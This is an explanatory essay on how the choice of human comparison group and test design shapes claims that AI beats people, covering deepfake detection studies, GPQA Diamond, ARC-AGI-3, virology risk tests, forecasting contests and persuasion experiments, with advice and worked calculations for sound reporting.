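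Both tests are useful. A company that knows which program its attackers use can train a detector on that program's output, so it needs to know how well the detector does on familiar fakes. A newspaper that receives a suspicious video from an unknown source needs to know how well the detector does on fakes from programs it wasn't trained on. It is a mistake to report either result as a general measure of how well AI detects fakes.

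People's scores depend on preparation too. In the study by Groh and colleagues, the people who scored 66% knew they were looking for fakes. Participants in *Diverse Misinformation* didn't know, and scored about 15 points lower, close to guessing. When people in the Groh study could see the detector's prediction, their accuracy rose to 73%, higher than that of people or the detector alone, although a wrong prediction often made them less accurate.

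### An average over 95 detectors

In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) compared people with far more detectors. They used two sets of 1,000 videos, and half of each set was fake. One set was a sample from DF40, a standard benchmark made from YouTube videos in which faces are mostly frontal and clearly visible. For the other, 100 volunteers filmed themselves at home doing everyday things such as drinking from a mug, and the team made the fakes by swapping in other people's faces with free software. A hundred people judged each set, each watching 60 videos.

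| Videos | Average person | Average of 95 detectors | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF40 benchmark | 74% | 61% | 93% |
| Home videos | 78% | 54% | 63% |

The paper concludes that people outperform AI on both sets. On the benchmark, that conclusion depends on how the team chose and averaged the detectors. The 95 detectors come from 32 designs, each trained separately on three collections of videos, minus one combination that couldn't be trained. All 95 count equally in the average, including nine that scored 50% because they labeled virtually every benchmark video fake or virtually every one real.

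The collection of videos used to train a detector mattered most. Of the 32 detectors trained on other videos from DF40, 15 beat the average person on the benchmark, compared with only one of the other 63. Someone who needed a detector would choose one of the best, so the average of all 95 is a poor guide to what software can do. Picking the best of 95 after seeing the results slightly exaggerates its performance, but luck can't explain a score of 93% on 1,000 videos.

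People's lead on the home videos is much more secure, because no detector matched the average person. Some detectors had a badly placed cutoff for calling a video fake, including one that was 51% accurate on the benchmark despite an AUC of 0.77. But people would still have led on the home videos if the cutoffs had been better, because the average AUC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff, was 0.85 for people and 0.58 for detectors.

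None of the 95 detectors had trained on the home videos, so the study can't show how well a detector built for such footage would do. Both the home videos and the benchmark include fakes made with the face-swapping program InSwapper, which suggests that unfamiliar footage can be as much of a problem as unfamiliar fakes. In the home videos, people turned away, moved around and sometimes left the frame. This apparently didn't hinder the human judges, who did slightly better on these videos than on the benchmark.

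Postiglione and colleagues also combined the judges' answers, giving more weight to those who did better on other videos. About six people had seen each video, while all 95 detectors had judged every one:

| Videos | People combined | Detectors combined | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF40 benchmark | 89% | 87% | 94% |
| Home videos | 93% | 61% | 92% |

They argue from this that detection in the real world needs people and AI together. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the best single detector was about as accurate as the whole combination on the benchmark, and adding the detectors didn't improve on the people alone on the home videos.

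The combination did eliminate confident mistakes, which had affected up to 2% of videos when only people voted. But part of this improvement is automatic, because averaging a confident answer with an uncertain one gives a less confident answer. The team also points out that people and software never made a confident mistake on the same video. But on the benchmark, people's combined answers were confidently wrong on 19 of 1,000 videos and the detectors' combined answers on only one, so the mistakes were unlikely to overlap by chance.

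### Fakes picked to look real

Many tests of human judges use only the most convincing fakes. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested 165 people on pictures from a set of 120, half of them real photographs of men and women. To make the fakes, Pavão gave the captions of the real photographs to the image generator Midjourney, ran each caption several times and kept the most realistic result. People were right 54% of the time, recognizing 52% of the fakes and 56% of the real photographs.

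Testing viewers on only the best of several generated images can lower their score a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of a generator's images fool 70% of viewers and the rest fool 30%. Viewers would catch 62% of its images on average. If a researcher used the same generator to make four images for each caption and kept the most convincing, the same viewers would catch only 46%. With ten attempts per caption, they would catch 34%.

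Pavão acknowledges this bias but argues that the aim was to measure people on the hardest cases, and that people who post AI portraits online also tend to choose their most realistic result. The second point is a good one, because someone who wants to deceive others will rarely post a picture with six fingers on one hand. A test full of such pictures would overstate how well people can spot AI images.

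But this defence supports a narrower claim than the one in the title. The test shows that people struggle with fakes selected for realism, but not how they would do on AI images in general, many of which nobody has checked so carefully. Even within this set, the share of people who got an image right ranged from 26% to 87%, so some images were fairly easy to identify. People also took only about seven seconds per image on average, and slower answers were more accurate.

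Selecting images by eye can also widen the gap between people and software. It removes the flaws that people notice, but a detector may rely on pixel patterns that people can't see. Pavão tested no detectors, and comparing the 54% with a detector's score on ordinary Midjourney images would probably overstate the detector's advantage over people.

Studies of video support the idea that people and software have trouble with different fakes. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people caught 71% of the fakes rated easy and only 25% of those rated very difficult. *Deepfake detection* (2020) compared people with two detectors on 120 hand-picked videos from the Facebook collection. The detectors, which were trained on other collections, did poorly on fakes that people found very easy.

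People's accuracy may also depend on who appears in the fakes. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, participants watched and listened to real and fake videos of politicians. In one experiment, they caught 83% of the fakes in which an actor imitated the politician's voice and 72% of those with a computer-generated voice. The Florida students caught only 50% of fake videos of strangers. Viewers may know how a famous politician talks and what they are unlikely to say, but differences in the quality of the fakes could also explain the gap.

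Training might raise people's scores on faces. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) argue that teaching people to look for particular flaws has mostly failed. Their new method instead uses people's overall impressions of a face. This approach fits the Florida results in one respect, because a student who consistently mistakes fakes for real faces is responding to some difference between them and might only need to learn which kind of face it indicates.

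### Fakes from social media

Tests that researchers build themselves may not resemble what circulates online. Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, on social media or on a free detection website. They then ran well-known open-source detectors on this collection and compared the results with the detectors' scores on their original tests. These are the AUCs of the three video detectors:

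| Video detector | Original tests | Flagged videos |
|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 |

Two of the three did no better than guessing. According to the paper's abstract, AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The figures in the table imply a fall of about 41% for video, which still brings the average AUC close to chance.

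Newer kinds of fake and the way the items were collected each explain some of the drop. People tend to flag items they can't easily judge, so the real items in the collection are probably more suspicious than ordinary videos and photographs. This resembles a breast screening test in which many of the healthy women have had a biopsy. The scores are a good guide to how detectors would do on items that worried users submit, but less so for everything people post.

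Some detectors couldn't process every file, for example because a video was too long or showed too little of a face. The team left those files out of each affected detector's score, which may have helped the detectors.

Chandra and colleagues also tested commercial detectors and retrained the open-source ones on part of the collection. The commercial and retrained detectors both did better than the original open-source versions, but Chandra and colleagues write in their abstract that these detectors don't yet match the accuracy of forensic analysts. No analysts took the test, so this claim doesn't come from a direct comparison between analysts and software.

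The figure for analysts comes from the people who set the reference standard. Three experienced labellers and four research interns decided which items were fake, and the team's leader rechecked a tenth of them. The second label differed from the first for 7% to 9% of the rechecked items, depending on the medium. From this, the team inferred that accuracy of at least 90% should be possible.

The labellers had much more information than the detectors, which had only the file. They searched for the original source of each item and read articles by professional fact-checkers. For some audio clips, they also considered the verdicts of commercial detectors. They could answer "unknown", and the team then dropped the item. The 90% is a reasonable target for a newsroom that has time to investigate, but it isn't evidence that experts can see or hear fakes better than software can.

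The analysts may be more than 90% reliable, because most of the disagreements were over whether to call an item "unknown". One labeller said "real" and the other "fake" for at most 2.1% of the rechecked items. But agreement between two people who can read the same fact-checks is a poor measure of accuracy, because both will be wrong whenever the fact-check is wrong.

### The newest video generators

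The programs that make fakes have improved a great deal since most of these tests were run. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. These programs create the whole scene instead of only swapping a face. The team collected 271 real clips of one person speaking, in settings such as a press room or a studio interview. They then made 2,420 fakes from descriptions or first frames of those clips. Every clip was silent and lasted five seconds.

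People caught 52.6% of the fakes and recognized 76.0% of the real clips, so they could tell the difference to some extent. Someone who was guessing would call real clips and fakes fake at about the same rate, but these people called 24% of the real clips fake and more than twice that share of the fakes. The paper describes the 52.6% as near chance, and its full title includes "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", but this misreads the result.

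People's two scores correspond to an AUC of roughly 0.71, under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for shifting thresholds. The nine detectors in the study had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.70. People were therefore about level with the best detector and ahead of the other eight.

On an older collection, Celeb-DF++, people caught 74.5% of the fakes and recognized about as many real clips as before. By the same calculation, their AUC was about 0.83. The same nine detectors scored between 0.76 and 0.94, and four of them outscored people. The newer fakes were harder for both people and detectors, but the detectors' scores fell more.

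All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces, so the test measures how well that training carries over to a new kind of fake. It doesn't show that software in general has fallen behind. A detector trained on the output of the new generators could do far better, as the results on fake speech suggest.

The test also leaves out some of the fakes that people might worry about most. Shykula and colleagues used four commercial generators and three open-source ones, but they didn't fake official statements with the commercial ones because of the rules of the platform that provided them. All the fake press briefings in the test therefore come from the open-source generators. Clips from those generators were easier to catch for the two detectors that the team examined more closely, which had AUCs of 0.57 and 0.71 on them, compared with 0.35 and 0.48 on clips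 from the commercial generators.

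## How do these choices affect tests of AI capability and risk?

Developers of general-purpose AI models often describe a model's abilities by comparing it with experts. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes the model as comparable to or better than experts in roughly half of cases on an internal test of work from over 40 occupations. Such comparisons can also help a developer decide whether a model is dangerous. If a model can troubleshoot work with viruses as well as a specialist, the developer may want to restrict it before release.

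A wrong human score can therefore lead to a wrong decision about safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer restricts any model that matches experts on a biology test, and that one new model scores 40% and another 60%:

| How the developer measured experts | Experts' score | Model scoring 40% | Model scoring 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry, outside their specialty | 30% | Restrict | Restrict |
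| In their specialty, with their usual tools | 50% | Release | Restrict |
| Best answer from a panel on each question | 80% | Release | Release |

If the middle row is the fair measurement, the low baseline makes the weaker model look more dangerous than it is, and the high baseline makes the stronger model look safer than it is. The second error is usually worse, because releasing a dangerous model could help someone cause mass harm, while a needless restriction inconveniences researchers. Caution still doesn't justify measuring experts badly, since a developer can measure them well and act before a model reaches their score.

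AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) argues that companies have begun to make the second mistake by raising their thresholds for concern so high that real virologists might count as harmless because they score below the leading models. If an average specialist already knows enough to do serious damage, a developer shouldn't wait until a model beats the best specialist.

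### Two expert scores on GPQA Diamond

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to look up. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), other experts who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web.

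Developers usually quote scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. The subset includes a question only if both of its expert validators answered correctly and most of the non-experts answered wrongly. Because those same answers were used to select the questions, the gap between the two groups looks larger than it would on new questions.

If the makers had applied this rule strictly, the validators would have scored 100% on Diamond. Their published score is 81.2%, so Diamond must include some questions that a validator first answered wrongly. The score is still probably too high, because lucky guesses helped some questions qualify, which is another case of regression to the mean.

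OpenAI later recruited its own experts with PhDs. They scored just under 70%, according to a passage from *Nature* that Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* reprints. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that its o1 model had become the first to surpass human experts on the test. Whether it had depends on the experts:

| Judge | Score on GPQA Diamond |
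|---|---|
| Original expert validators | 81.2% |
| o1, most common of 64 answers | 78.0% |
| o1, one answer per question | 77.3% |
| Experts recruited by OpenAI | 69.7% |

OpenAI's baseline is better in principle because nobody chose the questions by looking at its experts' answers. But the announcement doesn't give the number of experts, how long they had or what they could look up, so they may have worked under worse conditions than the validators. OpenAI was careful to claim only that o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

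The mix of subjects also affects the score. With one answer per question, o1 got 93% in physics, 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry. It would have scored below 70% on a test with no physics, though the experts might also have done worse on that test.

Both human scores are still in use. R&D World reports that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares models with the validators' 81.2%. The *GPQA* page in a collection of tests maintained by the UK AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, uses 69.7%. It credits that figure to the paper that introduced GPQA, but it is the score of OpenAI's experts. In the page's December 2025 test runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7%, which is above one baseline and below the other. The conditions under which models are tested also affect the comparison. GPT-5.1 scored only 65.2%, but it finished in two minutes, while Gemini 3 Pro took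 70 minutes and scored 92.9%. GPT-5.1 had probably done little reasoning, so its score is a poor guide to its best performance.

Current models outperform experts on GPQA Diamond whichever of the two baselines is used, so the choice of baseline now matters mainly for dating when AI overtook them. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard that has stopped testing new models because scores are so high, lists a top score of 95.45%, or 189 of 198 questions. Some of the remaining nine may have no reliable answer. When new experts checked the questions for *FindTheFlaws* (2025), they disagreed with the question writers on some, and the team marked seven of the 198 as unreliable.

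### Puzzles that at least two people solved

GPQA selects for questions that only specialists can answer. Other tests select for tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) states this as a guideline. Reading a clock is another such task. On a test cited in Stanford HAI's report, people were right about 90% of the time, while the best model in March 2026 was right 51% of the time. Reporting only this kind of test would make AI look far weaker than reporting only GPQA.

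The ARC Prize Foundation launched the newest test in its series, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), about ten members of the public tried each candidate game in San Francisco. The foundation considered a game for the test only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. It sent the other games back to their developers for changes.

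The paper then reported that humans can solve 100% of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. The 100% means only that at least two people solved each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the individual results for the 25 public games, and they add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. The private games used for official scores are harder, so people probably solved them less often.

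Even the 42% is an uncertain measure of what people can do. Across all the candidate games, the typical failed attempt lasted about six minutes, although players had at least 20. They earned $5 for each game they solved, so some may have dropped a hard game to try an easier one, and more patient players would probably have solved more. On the other hand, the foundation probably raised the success rate by excluding the sessions of people who rushed through with little effort and by not counting attempts of 30 actions or fewer.

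The AI's score instead measures how few actions it uses compared with a human baseline. For each level, the foundation divides the baseline number of actions by the number the AI used, then squares the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The baseline was originally the second-best player's count, and is now the median for people who finished the level, which leaves out those who got stuck. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out at the launch that people and machines weren't measured on the same scale.

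To put people and models on one scale, the foundation could score each participant by the same formula, with zero for unfinished levels. The average person would then score well below 100%. This wouldn't have changed the result at launch, because people fully solved 42% of the public games they tried and the models made almost no progress. Moving the baseline from the second-best player to the median raised scores by only about half a point.

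The difference matters more for a model in the middle of the scale. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% for Astra in a simple setup, where the model could carry forward only its own written notes. That score may well be above the average participant's, though it looks like a clear defeat when compared with "humans, 100%". In a second setup, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, Astra reached 99.9%.

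In that second setup, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is a stronger result than beating a typical member of the public, because the baseline excludes everyone who failed. ARC Prize still doesn't claim the model has human-level general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks.

### Virologists tested on their own specialties

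An expert baseline probably matters most in tests of biological risk. The biosecurity organization SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment or what to do next. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three most common publicly described tests that developers use to judge biological risk.

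SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team made its virology test. Virologists with almost six years of research experience on average wrote over 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The team dropped questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web and left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 included an image.

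To measure expert performance, the team gave each virologist questions from the areas they had named as their specialties. The virologists could use the internet, and according to AI Frontiers, they didn't get questions they had helped write or review. Matching questions to specialties protects against setting the expert baseline too low. Virologists specialize, so a random sample of questions would have tested many of them on methods they had never used, making the AI look more dangerous by comparison.

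| Judge | Score | Share of virologists it beat |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 75% |
| Average virologist | 22.1% | |

The models' scores in this table cover the whole test, while the virologists' average covers only the questions matched to them. The last column is fairer because it compares the model with each virologist on the same questions. The model still leads there, so its lead isn't due to the difference in questions. Dropping questions that were easy to look up may have made the lead look larger, if virologists and models would both have got most of them right.

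An average of 22% is surprisingly low for people working in their own specialty. A few virologists agreed on each reference answer, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than expected at finding that consensus, while the models are good at it. SecureBio suggests that the models combine what many specialists have written. It also found a few cases in which AI systems consistently disagreed with the reference answer, so some of those answers may be wrong.

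In practice, virologists ask colleagues when an experiment fails, and a group of them would probably score higher than 22%. The test therefore doesn't show that a model is better than a good laboratory. For assessing risk, though, the single expert may be the right comparison, because the worry is about someone who has no colleagues to ask. Such a person could benefit even from a model somewhat worse than an expert.

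One objection to the test is that anyone able to ask such detailed questions must already know a lot of virology. SecureBio partly accepts this but replies that beginners can get far enough to get stuck by using tutorials, manuals and the same AI models, and that the test covers the problems where they then most need experienced help. It also acknowledges that the test doesn't measure hazard itself, because researchers use all the methods in it every day for beneficial work. SecureBio left it to later studies to find out whether AI advice improves results in a laboratory.

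AI Frontiers draws a much bolder conclusion, that publicly available models with these skills raise the risk from bioweapons by orders of magnitude. It argues that hundreds of millions of people now have access to knowledge that only a few hundred top virologists had before. But that estimate also depends on how many people want to cause a pandemic and whether a lack of good advice is what stops them, and a written test can't measure either.

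The choice of test affects the conclusion as well. AI Frontiers gives expert averages for three other biology tests, which make models from about the same period look quite different:

| Test | Experts | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related concepts (WMDP) | 60% | 87% (o1) |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 22% | 44% (o3) |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 79% | 78% (o3) |
| Errors in laboratory protocols (BioLP-bench) | 38% | 34% (o4-mini) |

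A developer could cite the first two rows to argue that models had far surpassed experts, or the last two to argue that models still performed slightly worse. Different experts took each test, so differences in the people and their working conditions may explain some of the variation.

### Old expert scores in new model reports

Developers can reuse a test's expert score for years, even if they change the items. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, gives results for only the text questions in the virology test, leaving out the 172 of the current 279 questions that need an image. It warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the whole test. It also says that the human reference score for its pathogen tests comes from sets of questions chosen for particular experts, not from the complete test.

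These warnings are useful because the virologists' 22.1% comes from a version of the test with images in about two thirds of the questions. If image questions are harder for models than for virologists, removing them raises the AI's score more than it would raise the virologists' score, and comparing the new AI score with the old human one exaggerates the AI's lead. A proper comparison would use the virologists' answers to the same text questions. In Justen (2025), *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the text questions, about the same ratio as on the full test, so the images probably weren't the main reason for its lead.

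Model reports don't always give readers enough detail to judge these choices. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the *STREAM* reporting standard and found noticeable gaps, especially missing example questions and thin descriptions of how developers got the models to perform at their best. Thin descriptions can hide poor prompting, which gives false reassurance just as an inflated human score does.

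Expert comparisons can also arrive too late, however well the experts are chosen. The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, but the makers of the virology test didn't publish their results until 14 months later, in April 2025. They argue in *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* that this delay is a reason for more rigorous testing before release.

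### Which forecasters does AI beat?

Forecasting contests avoid many problems with answer keys, because events settle the answers. The result still depends on which people the AI competes against.

A contest with many casual entrants can make a bot look better than it is. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the places that bots took in three rounds of the Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, first among everyone and then among people who had answered more than 75% of the questions:

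| Cup | Among all entrants | Among active forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In spring 2026, the bot ranked in the top 3% of all entrants but in the lower half of active ones. Almost everyone it beat had answered too few questions to be a serious rival.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In October 2025, models forecast better than the median member of the public but worse than the superforecasters. The institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably matched the superforecasters by 2026.

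A reader commenting on an earlier announcement, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, objected that the benchmark compared a single model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The median usually beats most of the individuals in the crowd, so models may have overtaken a typical superforecaster some time before they matched the group. The group is still a fair comparison for someone who can afford to hire one.

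For some questions, the most useful comparison may be the price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, rather than a human or AI forecaster. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. An AI that copied the price would therefore outscore most of them without making any forecasts itself.

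### The best persuaders available

Some researchers have worked hard to avoid setting the human baseline too low. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in the UK discuss a political issue by text with either an AI or a human persuader. They measured how far each conversation moved people's opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

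| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of paid preparation | 9.7 |
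| AI | | | about 12.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned more for each conversation if they did well relative to the AI. Their coaching let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost, by 4.1 points in the study where they were coached. That gap is slightly larger than the table implies because the AI did better in that study than it did on average across the studies.

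If Hackenburg and colleagues had tested only members of the public, they would have found an AI lead of 8.2 points. Better persuaders cut that lead roughly in half but never eliminated it. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average, so the result doesn't depend on a few weak debaters lowering the human average.

The AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters when the team made it write at roughly their length and speed. It normally wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from delivering more information. Tests of risk should still use the unrestricted AI, because a political campaign or a fraudster would have no reason to limit its length or speed.

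The result was similar when money was at stake. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years tried to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. They raised average donations by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, but text chat with strangers may not be their strongest skill. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and that people may respond differently to messages from someone they know.

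The size of the lead also depends on when researchers measure it. When the team asked people for their opinions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points.

### A standard in place of a human score

A researcher can also grade an AI's work against a written standard without measuring how often people meet it. Suppose a research group gives a model tasks from the group's own work, grades the model's reports against the standard it expects of employees, and finds that 30% pass. If only 40% of the employees' own reports would pass, the model is close to them, but readers who assume that employees always pass might think the model is far behind.

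To find out, the group would have to mix its employees' reports with the model's and grade them all without knowing which were the model's. Until then, the 30% measures how often the model's work is good enough for the group to use, not whether it is worse than the staff's. A developer that mistook such a standard for the score humans would get could be falsely reassured about a dangerous model.

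## What should a sound human comparison report?

Readers who doubt a reported gap between AI and human judges can often correct it themselves if the researchers published enough about the test. The table lists the minimum a study should report, with examples from an invented study in which a newspaper compares a fake-image detector with its picture editors.

| What to report | Example | What can go wrong without it |
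|---|---|---|
| The intended claim | The detector makes fewer errors than our editors on images that readers send in | Researchers choose whichever claim suits the scores |
| Items at each stage, with reasons for exclusions | 1,060 images collected; 60 duplicates, 30 blurred images and 70 ambiguous-looking ones dropped; 900 left | A filter removes mainly one side's errors |
| Class proportions in the test and in use | 50% fake in the test, about 5% in readers' submissions | Accuracy on a balanced test passes for accuracy at work |
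| Source of the correct answers | Camera originals and image generators' records; no editor in the test helped | Raters help to write the key that marks them |
| Who the raters were and how they worked | 12 of our 15 editors, usual pay, two weeks, reverse image search allowed | A weak or hurried group stands in for "humans" |
| Items and scoring for each side | Both judged the same 900 files, and "not sure" counted as wrong | Scores from two different tests look comparable |
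| The AI's version and threshold | Threshold set on 500 other images before the test | Researchers pick the threshold with the best result |
| Results by difficulty and by rater | Scores on obvious and subtle fakes, and for each editor | An average hides where the AI leads, and over whom |

Researchers should write down the claim before the test, because most of the other choices depend on it. The newspaper wants to replace a check that its editors now make, so it needs to test those editors, with their usual tools, on images like the ones readers send. Results from these 12 editors couldn't support a claim that no human can spot such fakes.

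For each exclusion, readers also need to know whether the person who made it had seen either side's answers, because seeing them makes a biased exclusion much more likely.

Readers also need to know how the raters saw each item. *HumanVQA* tested people on 960 questions about images, each with two possible answers. When people saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and viewed the image for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first score and six beat the second.

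Even the higher score isn't the best people can do. On V*, which tests perception of small details in large images, participants reached only 60.6% under the better conditions, although the original V* paper reported a human score of 98.95%. The participants couldn't zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens. The team recommends letting people zoom in on such tests or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

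### How often the details are missing

Of the 49 benchmark reports with a human score that the *HumanVQA* team audited, 28 didn't say how many people took the test. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, found similar gaps in 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences. In each paper, people had rated long texts written by AI. The team checked for 20 details, including these:

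| Detail | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Number of items rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Where the raters were recruited | 35% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Statistical measures | 9% |
| A calculation of how many items the study needed | 0% |

More than half of the papers reported seven or fewer of the 20 details, and none reported them all. Not every detail applies to every study, but Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to report about 15 or 16. They gave credit for any mention, however brief, so the table probably understates the problem. But most of these papers didn't test people against AI, so the percentages are only a rough guide to reporting in papers that do.

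Mei and colleagues argue that most of the essentials fit in one paragraph, and they wrote one about their own study as a model. The agreement figures for yes-or-no questions in that paragraph and in their methods section don't match (73% in one and 81% in the other). Even people who study reporting make mistakes, which is a good reason to publish the underlying answers as well as a summary.

Medical studies also have reporting gaps. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, Zhao, Packer and colleagues reviewed 34 studies in which radiologists looked for cancer with and without AI advice. The median study had five or six readers and about 160 images, and on average about half the patients had cancer. Of the 23 studies whose results the team could pool, only one clearly stated its threshold. Only two studies gave a confidence interval for the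 difference the advice made.

One study in the review used 52 cancers of the oesophagus that every radiologist at the hospital had missed. Because the paper reported this, Zhao and colleagues could explain why its results looked so unusual. If the paper had said only "52 cancers", readers could not have known that the cases were chosen because radiologists had missed them.

### Correcting for a different mix of items

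If researchers report results by difficulty, a reader can work out the scores for a different mix of items. Suppose people score 95% on easy items and 60% on hard ones, while an AI scores 92% and 75%:

| Share of hard items | People | AI | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67.0% | 78.4% | 11.4 |
| 20% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 91.5% | 90.3% | −1.2 |

The AI leads by 15 points on hard items and trails by 3 on easy ones. If h is the share of hard items, its overall lead is 15h − 3(1 − h), or 18h − 3. The lead is zero when one item in six is hard. Someone who knows roughly what share of the items at work are hard can put that share into the formula.

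This correction, called reweighting, needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the answers being tested, such as ratings from a separate panel. It also increases the effect of chance on the score. If the original test had 80 hard items and 20 easy ones, and a reader reweights it so that easy items make up 80% of the score, each easy item counts for 4 points instead of 1. One different answer on an easy item could then reverse the 0.6-point lead.

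Difficulty may also be the wrong feature to sort by. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, compared 134 online workers with an image-recognition network. Both learned five classes of computer-generated object from five examples each, and a new class from a single example. They then sorted further pictures:

| Pictures | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
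| Five-example classes, easy | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Five-example classes, hard | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| New class, easy | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| New class, hard | 70.4% | 36.7% |

On the five-example classes, the AI leads once more than about 20% of the pictures are hard, but on the new class, people lead by 34 to 41 points. If half of all pictures were hard, people would lead overall once about 7% of the pictures showed the new class. Reporting results only by difficulty would hide the effect of the new class, which mattered most. It therefore makes sense to report results separately for any feature that might affect one side more than the other, such as image quality or the program that made a fake.

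### Setting limits on the effect of dropped items

Readers can also work out how much the dropped items could have changed the result. Let e be the share of items the researchers dropped and d the AI's lead over people on the rest, both written as fractions. The AI's lead on the dropped items could be anywhere from −1 (100 points worse than people) to 1 (100 points better), so its lead on the full set must lie between (1 − e)d − e and (1 − e)d + e.

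In the newspaper's study, the editors and the detector judged 900 of 1,000 different images, so e, the share of images dropped, is 10%. If the detector led by 5 points on those 900, they contribute 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points to its lead on the full set. The dropped images could add or subtract up to 10 points, so the full lead lies between −5.5 and 14.5 points. The published result therefore doesn't show whether the editors or the detector did better on the full set.

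The value of d must exceed e/(1 − e) to guarantee a lead on the full set. That is about 11 points if researchers dropped 10% of the items and 25 points if they dropped 20%. In the study by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, ChatGPT led crowd workers by about 25 points, but the accuracy figures left out about 21% of the texts. Its lead on all the texts could therefore have been from −1 to 41 points. The lower limit is very unlikely, because ChatGPT would have had to get every disputed text wrong while the crowd workers got every one right.

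Researchers can narrow these limits without testing anyone again by running the AI on the dropped items. Suppose the newspaper's detector gets 60% of its 100 dropped images right. People could have scored anything from 0% to 100% on them, so the detector's lead on those images lies between −40 and 60 points. Its lead on the full set then lies between 0.5 and 10.5 points. Both limits are above zero, so the detector did better than people on the whole collection.

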